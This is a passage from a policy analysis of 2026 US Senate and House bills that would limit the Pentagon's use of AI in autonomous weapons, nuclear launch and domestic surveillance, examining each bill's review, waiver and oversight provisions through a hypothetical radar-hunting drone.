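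Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for a job it thought the product could not do safely, and the department could buy from someone else. His argument is stronger for a fixed limit that both sides agree on in advance than for the arrangement Michael described. If officers had to call a company for an exception during a battle, one of its executives would be helping to make an operational decision.

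Neither objection applies to a limit set by Congress, which the Constitution empowers to make rules for the armed forces. Anyone who thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI has a reason to want Congress to decide. Opponents can still argue that a particular statute would restrict commanders too much, but they would be objecting to its content rather than to who wrote it.

The department can also easily avoid a supplier's limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. And no restriction on Claude would affect the radar-hunting drone if it used specialized software to recognize radar signals, as such weapons did long before general-purpose AI models existed.

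### What "any lawful use" leaves to the law

Under a contract that permits every lawful use, the only limits are those set by law. Amodei illustrated the problem with surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. Such a contract would allow this to the extent that it is legal.

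The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, so a commander could not lawfully send a drone to attack civilians. But no statute requires a person to approve a drone's targets or watch the attack. Directive 3000.09 sets standards for human judgment, but lawyers could dispute whether a use that violated it would be "lawful" under a supplier's contract. The department could avoid that dispute by changing the directive. At a Senate hearing, Slotkin told Pentagon nominees that there was "really no law" on the use of AI, and she blamed Congress rather than them.

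If Congress prohibited a use of AI, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause would immediately exclude that use. The prohibition would also bind the department when it used software it had written itself. Suppliers would be no better able to detect a violation, because they still could not see what the military was doing with their products.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the US Senate on March 17, as S. 4113. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The department also could not use AI to monitor or target people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, or to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision."

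The press release from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), describes that last provision differently, as a ban on the department firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization." The bill does not use that phrase, which readers would naturally take to mean that a person must approve each attack. It repeats the directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment and adds "supervision," but defines neither. Supervision could mean watching each attack with the ability to stop it, or following the mission from a headquarters.

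The bill would also require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023." If the department later weakened the directive, as it might after the president's June order, the 2023 version would still bind it. But that version has its own waiver for urgent military need, so the department could argue that using the waiver to skip the senior review was consistent with the directive.

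The bill's waiver has tighter conditions than the directive's, but it lets the department set aside more.

| | Directive 3000.09 and current law | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive | Deputy secretary of defense | Secretary of defense, who may not delegate the decision |
| What the waiver sets aside | The senior reviews | The bill's limits on AI in autonomous weapons, including the requirement for human judgment and supervision |
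| Grounds | "Urgent military need" | Extraordinary national security circumstances, plus evidence that the weapon errs no more often than trained people |
| Duration | No limit | Up to one year, renewable for up to one year |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days | Within 5 days |

The AI Guardrails Act would let the secretary permit lethal force with less human judgment than it otherwise requires, whereas a waiver under the directive leaves the directive's human judgment standard in place. The law of war would still apply. The bill doesn't specify whether the secretary could renew a waiver more than once. It allows no waiver for the limits on nuclear launch and domestic surveillance.

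The notice to Congress would have to state the reasons for the waiver, how long it was likely to last, and when and where the military meant to use the weapon. It would also have to cover operator training, monitoring after deployment and the test results behind the claim about error rates. The department would have to notify Congress again if it substantially changed the weapon's software, missions or targets. As under current law, a classified annex could keep some of this from the public.

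### The radar-hunting drone under Slotkin's bill

Suppose the commander sends the drone to search its 10-kilometer square for an hour, and the drone's software counts as AI under the 2020 definition that the bill borrows. Destroying a radar that has a crew is very likely to involve lethal force. If the radar is unattended, the department might argue that the attack is not lethal and only has to be consistent with the 2023 directive.

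While the radio link works, an operator can watch the drone and stop an attack, which should satisfy any reasonable reading of "supervision." If the enemy jams the link, the department could argue that the commander had already provided the appropriate level of supervision by limiting the area and time and checking the map for airports. A critic could reply that nobody can supervise a weapon they can neither see nor stop. The bill's wording supports both arguments because "appropriate" modifies "supervision" as well as "judgment."

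The choice between these readings also determines whether Congress learns about the drone through the bill. The bill requires notice only for a waiver, and the department doesn't need a waiver if it decides that the launch decision was enough human oversight.

If it did reach that conclusion, the secretary would have to certify that the probability of the drone acting against the commander's intent was no higher than the documented error rate of trained operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. If operators attacked the wrong radar in 4 out of 100 realistic trials, for example, the drone could have an error rate of up to 4 percent. But a remote operator can't choose a radar when the link is jammed, so there may be no human error rate for the conditions that made the waiver necessary. Testers might compare the drone with pilots in crewed aircraft or with operators who have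 a working link, and it could pass against one group and fail against the other.

A single waiver could cover hundreds of launches over a year. The bill, like the reporting laws already in force, does not require information about any individual mission.

### Nuclear launch as a simpler case

The nuclear clause in the same bill prohibits using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." It does not use the word "appropriate," and it has no exceptions.

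Lawmakers had tried to pass such a rule before. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill, but in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 it adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is weaker than a ban because it does not forbid any particular system. The Senate committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would go further and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

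A nuclear launch is easier to legislate for because the law can identify one decision and require a human to make it. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the order passes through an established chain of people. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If investigators had to check whether a person had made the decision, they would know which order to look for.

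The radar-hunting drones are a much harder problem. One commander could start hundreds of attacks within an hour. Planners choose the squares, engineers decide how closely a signal must match a known radar, the commander orders the launch, and operators watch some of the screens. Each influences which radar a drone destroys, so a law has to specify whose decision counts.

The difference between the nuclear and drone rules is partly political. Congress could write a drone rule as clear as the nuclear one by requiring a person to approve every target. But that would stop drones from attacking when jamming cuts their link to the operator, so the military has an obvious reason to resist it. Hardly anyone claims that the United States would benefit from letting software start a nuclear war.

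Even the nuclear rule, which bans using AI to execute a launch, does not clearly cover software that analyzes warnings of an attack or recommends a response. If AI produced a false alarm and the president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, addressed part of this problem in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on June 2 as S. 4656. Her bill prohibits using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today notes that the Senate committee's draft does not ban AI targeting. Selecting targets is harder to isolate than ordering a launch, since planners prepare target lists long before any war. The bill does not define selection, so if software flags a bunker in a satellite image and a planner adds it to the list, lawyers could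 disagree about whether AI selected it. The bill also lists nuclear targeting and launch among the "high-consequence" uses of AI that a senior official could approve, even though a later section prohibits both. The ban would presumably prevail, but the drafters would need to fix the inconsistency.

On conventional weapons, Gillibrand's bill is much stricter than Slotkin's. It would forbid the department to develop, buy, field or use any autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. Most resemble the directive's exemptions, such as supervised defenses against incoming missiles. One exception allows autonomous weapons to intercept surface-to-air missiles, but not to attack the radars that guide them, so the radar-hunting drone would be illegal even with an operator watching it. The bill also requires the secretary to certify semi-autonomous weapons before the military fields them. As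 written, that seems to include ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, which would be a large burden for weapons whose targets a person has already selected.

The secretary could not waive the ban. To field the drone, the department would have to ask Congress to approve it by name for a specific set of missions and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not carry them out. If the request reached the Senate floor, the Senate would have to hold an up-or-down vote after at most 10 hours of debate. Any approval would expire after three years. Members of Congress would make one identifiable decision about each weapon, but commanders and operators would still make the decisions about each mission.

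Gillibrand had no cosponsors when she announced the bill, and her office said she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Slotkin also wanted her proposal in the defense bill. She told NOTUS she expected the Senate committee to include it in its starting text, which would mean members of both parties had agreed to it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

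## The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act: official review before a weapon is used

On June 8, 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would require Pentagon officials to review each autonomous weapon but let them decide whether to approve it. Six days earlier, Senator Gillibrand, also a Democrat, had proposed that Congress approve autonomous weapons by name. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Department of Defense. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which used much of the bill's text in its draft defense bill two days later. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the department's dispute with Anthropic prompted the bill.

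The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4707, would add a section to the chapter on buying information technology in title 10, the military code. Most of the section's rules concern what officials must check before they develop or field a system.

### More autonomy, with people watching

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) begins by making it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable," with "continuous and rigorous human oversight." The directive does not call for more use of autonomy. Courts rarely enforce general statements of policy, but an official who wanted a weapon approved could cite the Act's statement to a doubtful colleague.

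The act also sets out five duties that closely resemble the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. The main addition is a monitoring duty, which would require the secretary of defense to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. Operators would also need to be able to detect unintended behavior and to disengage or deactivate a weapon that showed it. A crew that left a well-designed screen unattended could breach the monitoring duty without breaching the directive's design standard.

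The senators also left out the "transparent and auditable methodologies" and documentation that the department's principles call for. The bill calls only for "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, which would give an investigator less to examine.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a one-page summary of the bill, Senators Coons and Reed (2026) write that weapons would need a manual override until AI reached "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems." The bill contains no such threshold, although one of its exemptions loosely resembles it. Axios reported that the bill would require "humans in the loop," but the bill requires people who watch and can intervene, which is closer to "on the loop."

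### Reviews before prototyping and before fielding

Like the directive, the bill requires one review early in a weapon's development and another before fielding. It changes when the first review happens, who conducts both, and how long the result lasts.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the first review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
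| Who conducts it | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who conducts the review before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition, and vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long the result lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
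| What officials can waive | Both reviews | Only the updated legal review |

The earlier start matters because a military service that has already built and flown demonstration models may have spent a lot of money and be reluctant to redesign the weapon.

The change in reviewers is harder to defend. The directive requires three officials with different jobs to agree, including the policy under secretary, who considers a weapon's diplomatic and strategic effects. The bill gives that official no role and makes the vice chairman an adviser instead of an approver. The remaining reviewer runs the department's research and engineering, so the person checking a new weapon may also have promoted its technology. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the blacklisting of Anthropic, held that job in early 2026. One advantage of a single reviewer is that Congress could question one person about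 a bad decision instead of three who had each relied on the others.

At the first review, the under secretary would have to verify six of the directive's seven points: human judgment, limits on an attack, risk to non-targets, failure and tampering, test plans, and a preliminary legal review. The bill drops the point on AI principles. It copies the rest almost word for word, but one small change weakens the limits on an attack. Under the directive, a weapon must be designed to stay within the intended limits and to stop or request input if it cannot. The bill requires only one or the other. Engineers who designed the radar-hunting drone to stay inside its square would meet the bill's requirement without having to show what the drone does if jamming disrupts its navigation.

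Before a weapon is fielded, the under secretary would verify that demonstrations had shown people could exercise judgment with the finished weapon, that safeguards and monitoring were in place, and that lawyers had updated their review. The bill would assign the directive's other findings, on test results, training and controls, to the director of operational test and evaluation, but it doesn't require the under secretary to consider the director's results before verifying the weapon. Arms Control Today reported that the director's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

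The bill also never states what happens to a weapon that fails review, whereas the directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field such a weapon. The bill requires the secretary to ensure that each weapon "requires" review and verification, which presumably means that a weapon without them cannot proceed. Drafters could add a sentence to make this explicit.

### Levels of judgment that measure danger

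The bill requires the secretary to assign each weapon to one of two levels, based on the "appropriate level of human judgment" needed to reduce risks to troops and civilians. A Level 1 weapon poses "little to no risk to human life or safety" if it fails to act as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk.

Neither definition describes the judgment a person must exercise. An operator told that a drone is Level 2 would know that its failure could kill someone, but not whether to approve each target, watch the flight or only check the map before launch. No provision of the bill requires more oversight for a Level 2 weapon than for a Level 1 weapon, although Coons and Reed describe the levels in their summary as "scaling human oversight requirements to the level of risk."

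The levels would also do little to distinguish weapons. Almost anything that carries an explosive could kill someone if it malfunctioned, so a supervised drone over an empty desert and an unsupervised one over a port would both be Level 2. The test covers only failures, so it leaves out the danger from a weapon that works as designed, such as a drone that correctly finds a military radar on the roof of an apartment building.

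The Act also divides AI software into two levels, and the only practical effect is that Level 2 software needs a privacy assessment. Software counts as Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. Congress could give the weapon categories a practical effect by attaching a duty to each one. A law might let a commander approve a whole mission for the less dangerous weapons but require a person to approve each target for the more dangerous ones.

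### Expiry dates, similar variants and the legal waiver

A verification would expire after three years, whereas approvals under the directive do not expire. Officials would therefore have to review a weapon's accumulated software updates at least once every three years, even if no single update was substantial.

The provision on variants could undo some of this. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon also counts as verified, but the bill does not define similarity and, unlike the directive, does not list the kinds of change that matter. It also leaves open when a variant's three-year verification period begins. If officials verified the radar-hunting drone in March 2027 and the Air Force introduced a similar model in February 2030, the new model's verification might expire a month later or not until 2033.

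The bill also requires a new review of weapons that the department previously exempted under the directive, "as if" it had never deployed them, unless the bill exempts them too. It includes no transition period and does not specify whether crews may keep using these weapons until the review is finished. The bill is also unclear about weapons that senior officials approved under the directive rather than exempted.

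The waiver provision appears to contain a drafting mistake. It lets the research under secretary "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" if the military is deploying the weapon in response to a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest." The senators probably meant "for no longer than one year." As written, the provision authorizes only waivers of more than a year and sets no maximum.

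Even with the error, this waiver covers much less than the one in the directive. A weapon rushed into a war would still need a preliminary legal review and a demonstration that people could exercise judgment when using it. But lawyers would not have to compare the finished weapon with the design they had examined years before. The official who waived that comparison would also verify the weapon, and the bill does not require anyone to notify Congress of the waiver.

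### Weapons outside the rules

The bill exempts ten categories of weapon or equipment. Two resemble the directive's exemptions for operator-supervised defenses: one for intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and one for protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Seven cover things the directive does not regulate: nonlethal cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapons. The tenth, which is new, covers weapons without continuous human monitoring that the secretary finds safer and more reliable than supervised ones, if no defense committee objects.

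The Act's exemption for intercepting attacks is broader than the directive's, which covers only "local defense" of crewed bases, vehicles and ships. Because the Act omits that limit, a supervised weapon might qualify for the exemption while operating far from anything it was protecting.

The exemption for systems that are not weapons makes sense in the directive, which covers only weapons. But the bill also requires reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" that officials use in other ways, and mentions the analysts who work with them. One provision could therefore require a review of software that proposes targets for a person to approve, while the other could exempt it. A court would try to give both provisions some effect, but it is hard to predict which software it would exempt.

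An exemption also removes more requirements under the bill than under the directive, which exempts a weapon only from the senior reviews. The bill exempts a weapon from its oversight policy, monitoring duty and reviews, and also from its testing section, which applies only to systems that the policy covers. The directive's requirements would still apply to the weapon, but only for as long as the department kept them.

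### A defense committee's power to object

The bill includes an exemption for unsupervised weapons because constant monitoring might sometimes make a weapon worse. The secretary would first complete the ordinary review, then find the weapon "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the four congressional defense committees of the intended use, and the weapon would become exempt if none objected within 30 days. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the exemption as covering weapons that involve continuous supervision, but in the bill's text that phrase applies to the alternatives.

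The objection clause would let one committee veto the secretary's decision. This is very likely unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration law in that case let either chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to suspend a person's deportation. The House used this power in 1975 against Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court held that the House's vote was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Such an act must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto.

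A committee's objection would have the same kind of effect. It would keep a weapon under legal duties that would otherwise end, without a vote in either chamber or any role for the president. The attorney general's decision about Chadha became final only if neither chamber objected in time, and the Court still struck down the veto. The bill's defenders might make a similar argument, that the committee cancels nothing because the exemption does not exist until the 30 days have passed, but the Court's decision counts against it. The military subject does not help either, because the Constitution lists the few occasions when one chamber may act alone, such as the Senate's approval of treaties, and a committee's objection to a weapon is not among them.

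What would remain of the exemption depends on how much a court removed.

| What the court removes | What happens to an unsupervised weapon |
|---|---|
| Only the committee's power to block | It becomes exempt 30 days after the notice, even if a committee objects |
| The whole objection clause, including the 30 days | It becomes exempt once the secretary has made the finding and notified Congress |
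| The entire exemption | It stays subject to the reviews and the monitoring duty |

In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto and left the attorney general's power in place. It relied partly on a clause in the immigration law that preserved the rest of the act if a court struck down one part. The Coons-Reed bill has no such clause, but the Court held in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) that lacking one does not count against keeping the rest of a law. Judges ask whether Congress would have passed the remaining text without the veto. The 30-day wait could survive, because the Court in *Chadha* accepted laws that require the executive to report to Congress and wait.

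The most probable result is therefore an exemption that the secretary controls, with a delay during which committees can complain. There is still a serious argument for striking down the whole exemption, because the committees' power is the only outside check on it. A Congress that had just required constant monitoring might not have let the secretary end that monitoring alone.

A court might never decide the question, because few people could show that an exemption had harmed them in a way that would let them sue. The executive's lawyers would probably treat an objection as advice. Committees often get their way anyway, because they write the department's budget and policy laws. For decades the Pentagon got their consent before moving large sums between accounts, mostly by custom. But in March 2019 it moved $1 billion toward a border barrier despite a written objection from Adam Smith, the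 chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

Congress could constitutionally replace its legislative veto by requiring a new law for each exemption, as Gillibrand's bill does for whole weapons, or by setting up a fast vote on a resolution to block an exemption. The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to block a weapon the administration wanted.

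### The ban on lethal force without human judgment

Apart from the reviews, the bill would prohibit three uses of autonomy and AI: deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, monitoring or targeting people in the United States without a proper legal basis, and using lethal force with autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment."

The lethal force ban mainly affects exempt weapons, since for most weapons it adds little to the separate duty to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate judgment. The exemptions apply to the bill's policy, duties and reviews but not to its prohibitions, so even a weapon that no one has to monitor would need some human judgment in its use of lethal force. Only another statute could set this ban aside, whereas Slotkin's bill lets the secretary waive a similar one.

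But the ban does not specify what the judgment must involve. The two levels do not settle this, because the bill defines them only to categorize weapons during review. "Appropriate" can't always mean that someone watches the attack, because an exemption for unmonitored weapons would then be useless for lethal ones. The department could reasonably conclude that a commander's careful decision to launch was enough.

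A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole likely to make it "meaningless." The criticism applies even more strongly to the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, which lacks the supervision requirement in Slotkin's bill.

### The radar-hunting drone under the Coons-Reed bill

The Air Force would need verification from the under secretary for research before it built a prototype of the radar-hunting drone. Officials would place the drone in Level 2 because it might hit an airport's radar, but the category would not change how crews used it. After a second verification, the Air Force could field the drone for three years.

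With a working radio link, an operator could watch the drone search its 10-kilometer square and stop an attack on the wrong radar. That would satisfy the monitoring duty even if the operator approved no targets in advance. If jamming cut the link, nobody could monitor the drone or switch it off. This would probably violate the requirement that operators "retain" a means of intervention, though the department might argue that "consistently" monitoring a weapon allows for gaps. The safest way to comply would be to program the drone to break off when it lost contact.

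If the Air Force wanted the drone to continue after losing contact, it would need the exemption for unsupervised weapons, and the secretary would have to make a difficult comparison with a supervised model. In 100 hypothetical test missions under jamming, the unsupervised drone might destroy 80 enemy radars and two civilian ones, while a supervised model that turns back when it loses contact might destroy 15 enemy radars and no civilian ones. The unsupervised drone would be more reliable at finding its targets but less safe for civilians, and the bill requires it to be both more reliable and safer. Because the bill defines neither "safer" nor "reliable," the secretary could still conclude that the unsupervised drone is safer by counting the American pilots whom the surviving enemy radars might help to kill.

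If the secretary made that finding and the House Armed Services Committee objected on day 20, the drone would not be exempt under the text of the bill, but government lawyers would probably advise that the objection had no legal force. Once exempt, the drone would no longer have to be verified again every three years. A commander would still have to exercise appropriate judgment before sending it to use lethal force, but the bill does not require a record of what the commander knew about the airport.

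### Why supporters prefer reviews and critics want more

Coons and Reed present the reviews as a way to adopt AI faster as well as more safely. In their summary, they warn that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace. They argue that rigorous oversight "is not a brake on adoption" because commanders will use weapons more readily if they trust the checks behind them. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons says the safeguards are meant to prevent "deadly accidents or misfires," and Reed hopes the bill will provide a framework for other countries.

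Reviews also let officials examine each design and correct dangerous ones before they hurt anyone. A written verification would give Congress evidence, since a committee could check whether the verification existed when the military fielded the weapon and whether it had expired. The bill requires annual reports to the defense committees until 2037 but does not list what they must contain.

Other advocates want the law to apply at the moment of attack. Five days before Coons and Reed introduced their bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote to Reed and the other leaders of the armed services committees. They asked Congress to require a human operator to approve and engage each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." A weapon could pass both Coons-Reed reviews and fail that standard on every mission. ARI nevertheless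 welcomed the mandatory reviews in the Senate committee's draft, which Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, called an important step.

Another objection, from Just Security, is that the bill requires rigorous testing without setting benchmarks. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The bill would require plans to test such software to a "sufficient standard," but officials would decide what was sufficient. It also would not require officials to estimate how many civilians a new weapon might harm.

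Some opponents object to the whole approach because it assumes the military will field more autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch said in 2023 that the directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation of autonomous weapons systems." The Coons-Reed bill would make much of the directive's process law, along with a policy of using as much autonomy as practicable. Although Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association regarded the conditions in Slotkin's bill as strict, he told Responsible Statecraft that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. The department would have less need to get around Congress under the Coons-Reed bill, because its own officials would decide whether a weapon's design allowed enough human judgment and whether a commander had exercised it.

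## Two bills on what commanders must do: the HALO Act and the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

The Coons-Reed bill relies mainly on officials who review a weapon before the military uses it. Two other bills from the summer of 2026 also put duties on the people who order and run attacks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, on June 8, the same day as the Coons-Reed bill. In July, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group that proposed the much shorter Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act.

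### Weapons that identify, select or engage

Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication. Any one of these three abilities is enough, whereas the Pentagon's definition covers only weapons that can both select and engage targets.

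The change would affect ordinary homing missiles. The Pentagon considers a missile semi-autonomous if a pilot has selected the aircraft it chases. Under the HALO Act the same missile would be autonomous, because it engages the aircraft without further help. It would also fit the Act's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which still covers weapons meant to engage only targets a person has selected. Schiff's version of that definition leaves out the directive's sentence on "fire and forget" missiles, which might have resolved the overlap.

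The overlap matters because the Act exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system." Under a literal reading, few guided missiles would qualify for the exemption. Drafters could fix this by changing "or" to "and."

Other provisions make the Act narrower than its definition suggests. Most of its requirements apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. The Act also exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. Most of the rules would therefore not apply to software that lists targets for a person to consider.

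The exemption for systems that are not weapons may also undo the bill's limits on surveillance. A separate section prohibits the department from using AI to monitor people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The exemptions apply to that section too, so the department could argue that the ban does not cover surveillance software, which is not a weapon. Schiff almost certainly did not intend this, since *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the limits on surveillance as one of the bill's main purposes.

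### The designated commander

The secretary of defense would have to ensure that "each engagement or class of engagements" has a "designated commander" who is accountable under military and international law, however much AI contributed to the attack. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force."

The Act would also change what engineers must build. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, while the HALO Act calls for a design that makes the designated commander exercise it. For example, the planning software for the radar-hunting drone might block a launch until the commander had entered a search area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets.

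But the Act may designate the wrong person. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. The president and the secretary are civilians, so in a war this officer would usually be the four-star general or admiral in charge of American forces in the region. The word "administrative" adds a second candidate, because the officers who train and equip a unit often belong to a different chain of command from those who direct it in combat.

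A four-star commander could not study the map for each of hundreds of drone launches, so the Act lets one person answer for a class of engagements, such as all attacks on air-defense radars in one sector during one month. If a drone then hit an airport's radar, investigators could identify the person responsible, but that person would probably never have heard of the airport. The colonel who chose the search area would know more. Congress could place responsibility closer to the actual decision by designating the officer who authorized the particular launch.

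The Act also creates no new offense, so a commander can be accountable under it without being guilty of a crime. Under the law of war, commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did nothing to stop, but a drone that misreads a signal has not committed a crime. Just Security notes that existing rules on responsibility still apply when the military uses AI, but that blame is harder to assign when bad data, a wrong output, an operator's mistake and weak supervision all contribute. Designating a commander would give Congress someone to question, even if no one could be punished.

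### Limits on an attack and reviews after changes

The HALO Act would require a weapon to complete its engagements within a designated time and area and against "a designated set of potential targets." The time and area limits come from the directive, and the bill would turn them into law and add the limit on targets. The department added the area limit to the directive in 2023, which meant that it could no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography," as Scharre wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

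A commander could probably still designate a "set" as broad as "air-defense radars" and let the drone choose among them while its radio link worked. The Act copies the directive's definition of a "specific target group," which excludes general types of target, but does not use that term in this provision.

A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop the engagement until both an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem. Under the directive, a weapon may instead get more input from an operator and continue. The Act also requires a commander's review before a weapon attacks previously unauthorized targets or materially expands its search area. The actions that require review also include ones that break the law, which no commander could authorize, so the drafters presumably meant that the weapon must not take them.

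The HALO Act keeps the directive's two rounds of senior review, with three officials at each, and most of its exemptions. One change is that supervised weapons defending bases and ships would need review if the area they cover includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that the weapons can tell military targets from civilians there.

Schiff's bill would require a modified weapon to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, its targets or the other features that the directive lists "materially differ" from those that officials approved. The directive requires new reviews only if the differences are large enough to take the weapon outside the earlier approval. The bill omits that condition, so it should require new reviews for more updates, although it does not define "materially."

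This could delay important updates in a long war. Suppose the enemy introduces a new radar and engineers retrain the drone to recognize it. Both the algorithm and the target set have changed, so the drone probably needs two new reviews. The Act also requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram AI weapons rapidly, but that speed would help little if each important update had to wait for six signatures. A faster review for urgent updates would help, provided officials still had to test whether the new software confused the enemy radar with a civilian one.

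### Waivers, reports and remedies

The HALO Act contains no waiver. Neither the secretary nor the deputy secretary could set its requirements aside for an urgent military need.

It also has an unusually strong remedy for weapons already in service. The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would have another 180 days to review every covered weapon in use, so the review would be due about a year after enactment. If the secretary could not attest that a weapon complies with the Act's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. The department would therefore have to withdraw a weapon even if it was only unsure whether the weapon complied.

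The next lines weaken the requirement to stop all use immediately. They require a plan for fixing each noncompliant weapon, including a justification, "if any, for continued use of the system pending remediation," which would be unnecessary if all use had to stop. A separate report, due every six months, must also include the justification for keeping noncompliant weapons in the field. The department's lawyers could argue that Congress expected some of these weapons to stay in service, which would give the secretary something close to a waiver. Congress should either delete these phrases or set conditions and a time limit for continued use.

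The order to stop using a weapon also applies only to weapons already in use when the Act takes effect. If a weapon entered service later and turned out to break the rules, the Act would require the department to report it and plan a remedy, but would not expressly require the department to withdraw it.

The reports would give Congress more information about missions than it gets under current law. Every six months, the department would have to send the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers after-action reports on "significant operational use" of AI. The reports would assess how well human oversight worked and account for critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. The department would decide which uses were significant, so an attack on the wrong radar that hurt nobody might not appear. The Act would also require weapons to keep records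 detailed enough to review each engagement later.

The Act has no fines or criminal penalties, and it does not cut off funding for weapons that violate it. It requires the secretary to update protections for personnel who report misuse of AI, and to let them report anonymously or confidentially. But confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law." This may only mean that people cannot hide their own crimes by reporting them. It could also mean that an operator who reports a violation of the HALO Act loses confidentiality, because the report concerns a violation of law. Few operators would risk reporting a violation until Congress had clarified the wording.

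### When the drone loses its radio link

The Act's clearest restriction on the radar-hunting drone applies when communications fail. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must be designed so that, if communications are degraded or lost, it does not select and engage targets that an authorized operator has not already selected. This requirement covers "any" such weapon, so, unlike most of the Act, it may apply even to weapons without AI.

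The Department of Defense put nearly the same rule in its 2012 directive, but only for semi-autonomous weapons. Under that rule, a drone that needed a person to choose its targets could not start choosing them itself when the communications link failed. The Department left the rule out of the 2023 version, so officials can now approve a drone that keeps choosing targets under jamming. Schiff's bill would restore the prohibition and extend it to autonomous weapons, and no official could approve an exception.

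The effect on the drone depends on what people have done before the link fails.

| Before the link fails | What the drone may do afterward |
|---|---|
| An operator has designated one radar | Home in on that radar and destroy it |
| An operator has designated the three radars of one battery | Attack any of the three |
| The drone has chosen a radar while an operator watches | Break off, unless the operator has also selected that radar |
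| The drone has found nothing | Keep searching or fly home, but not attack |
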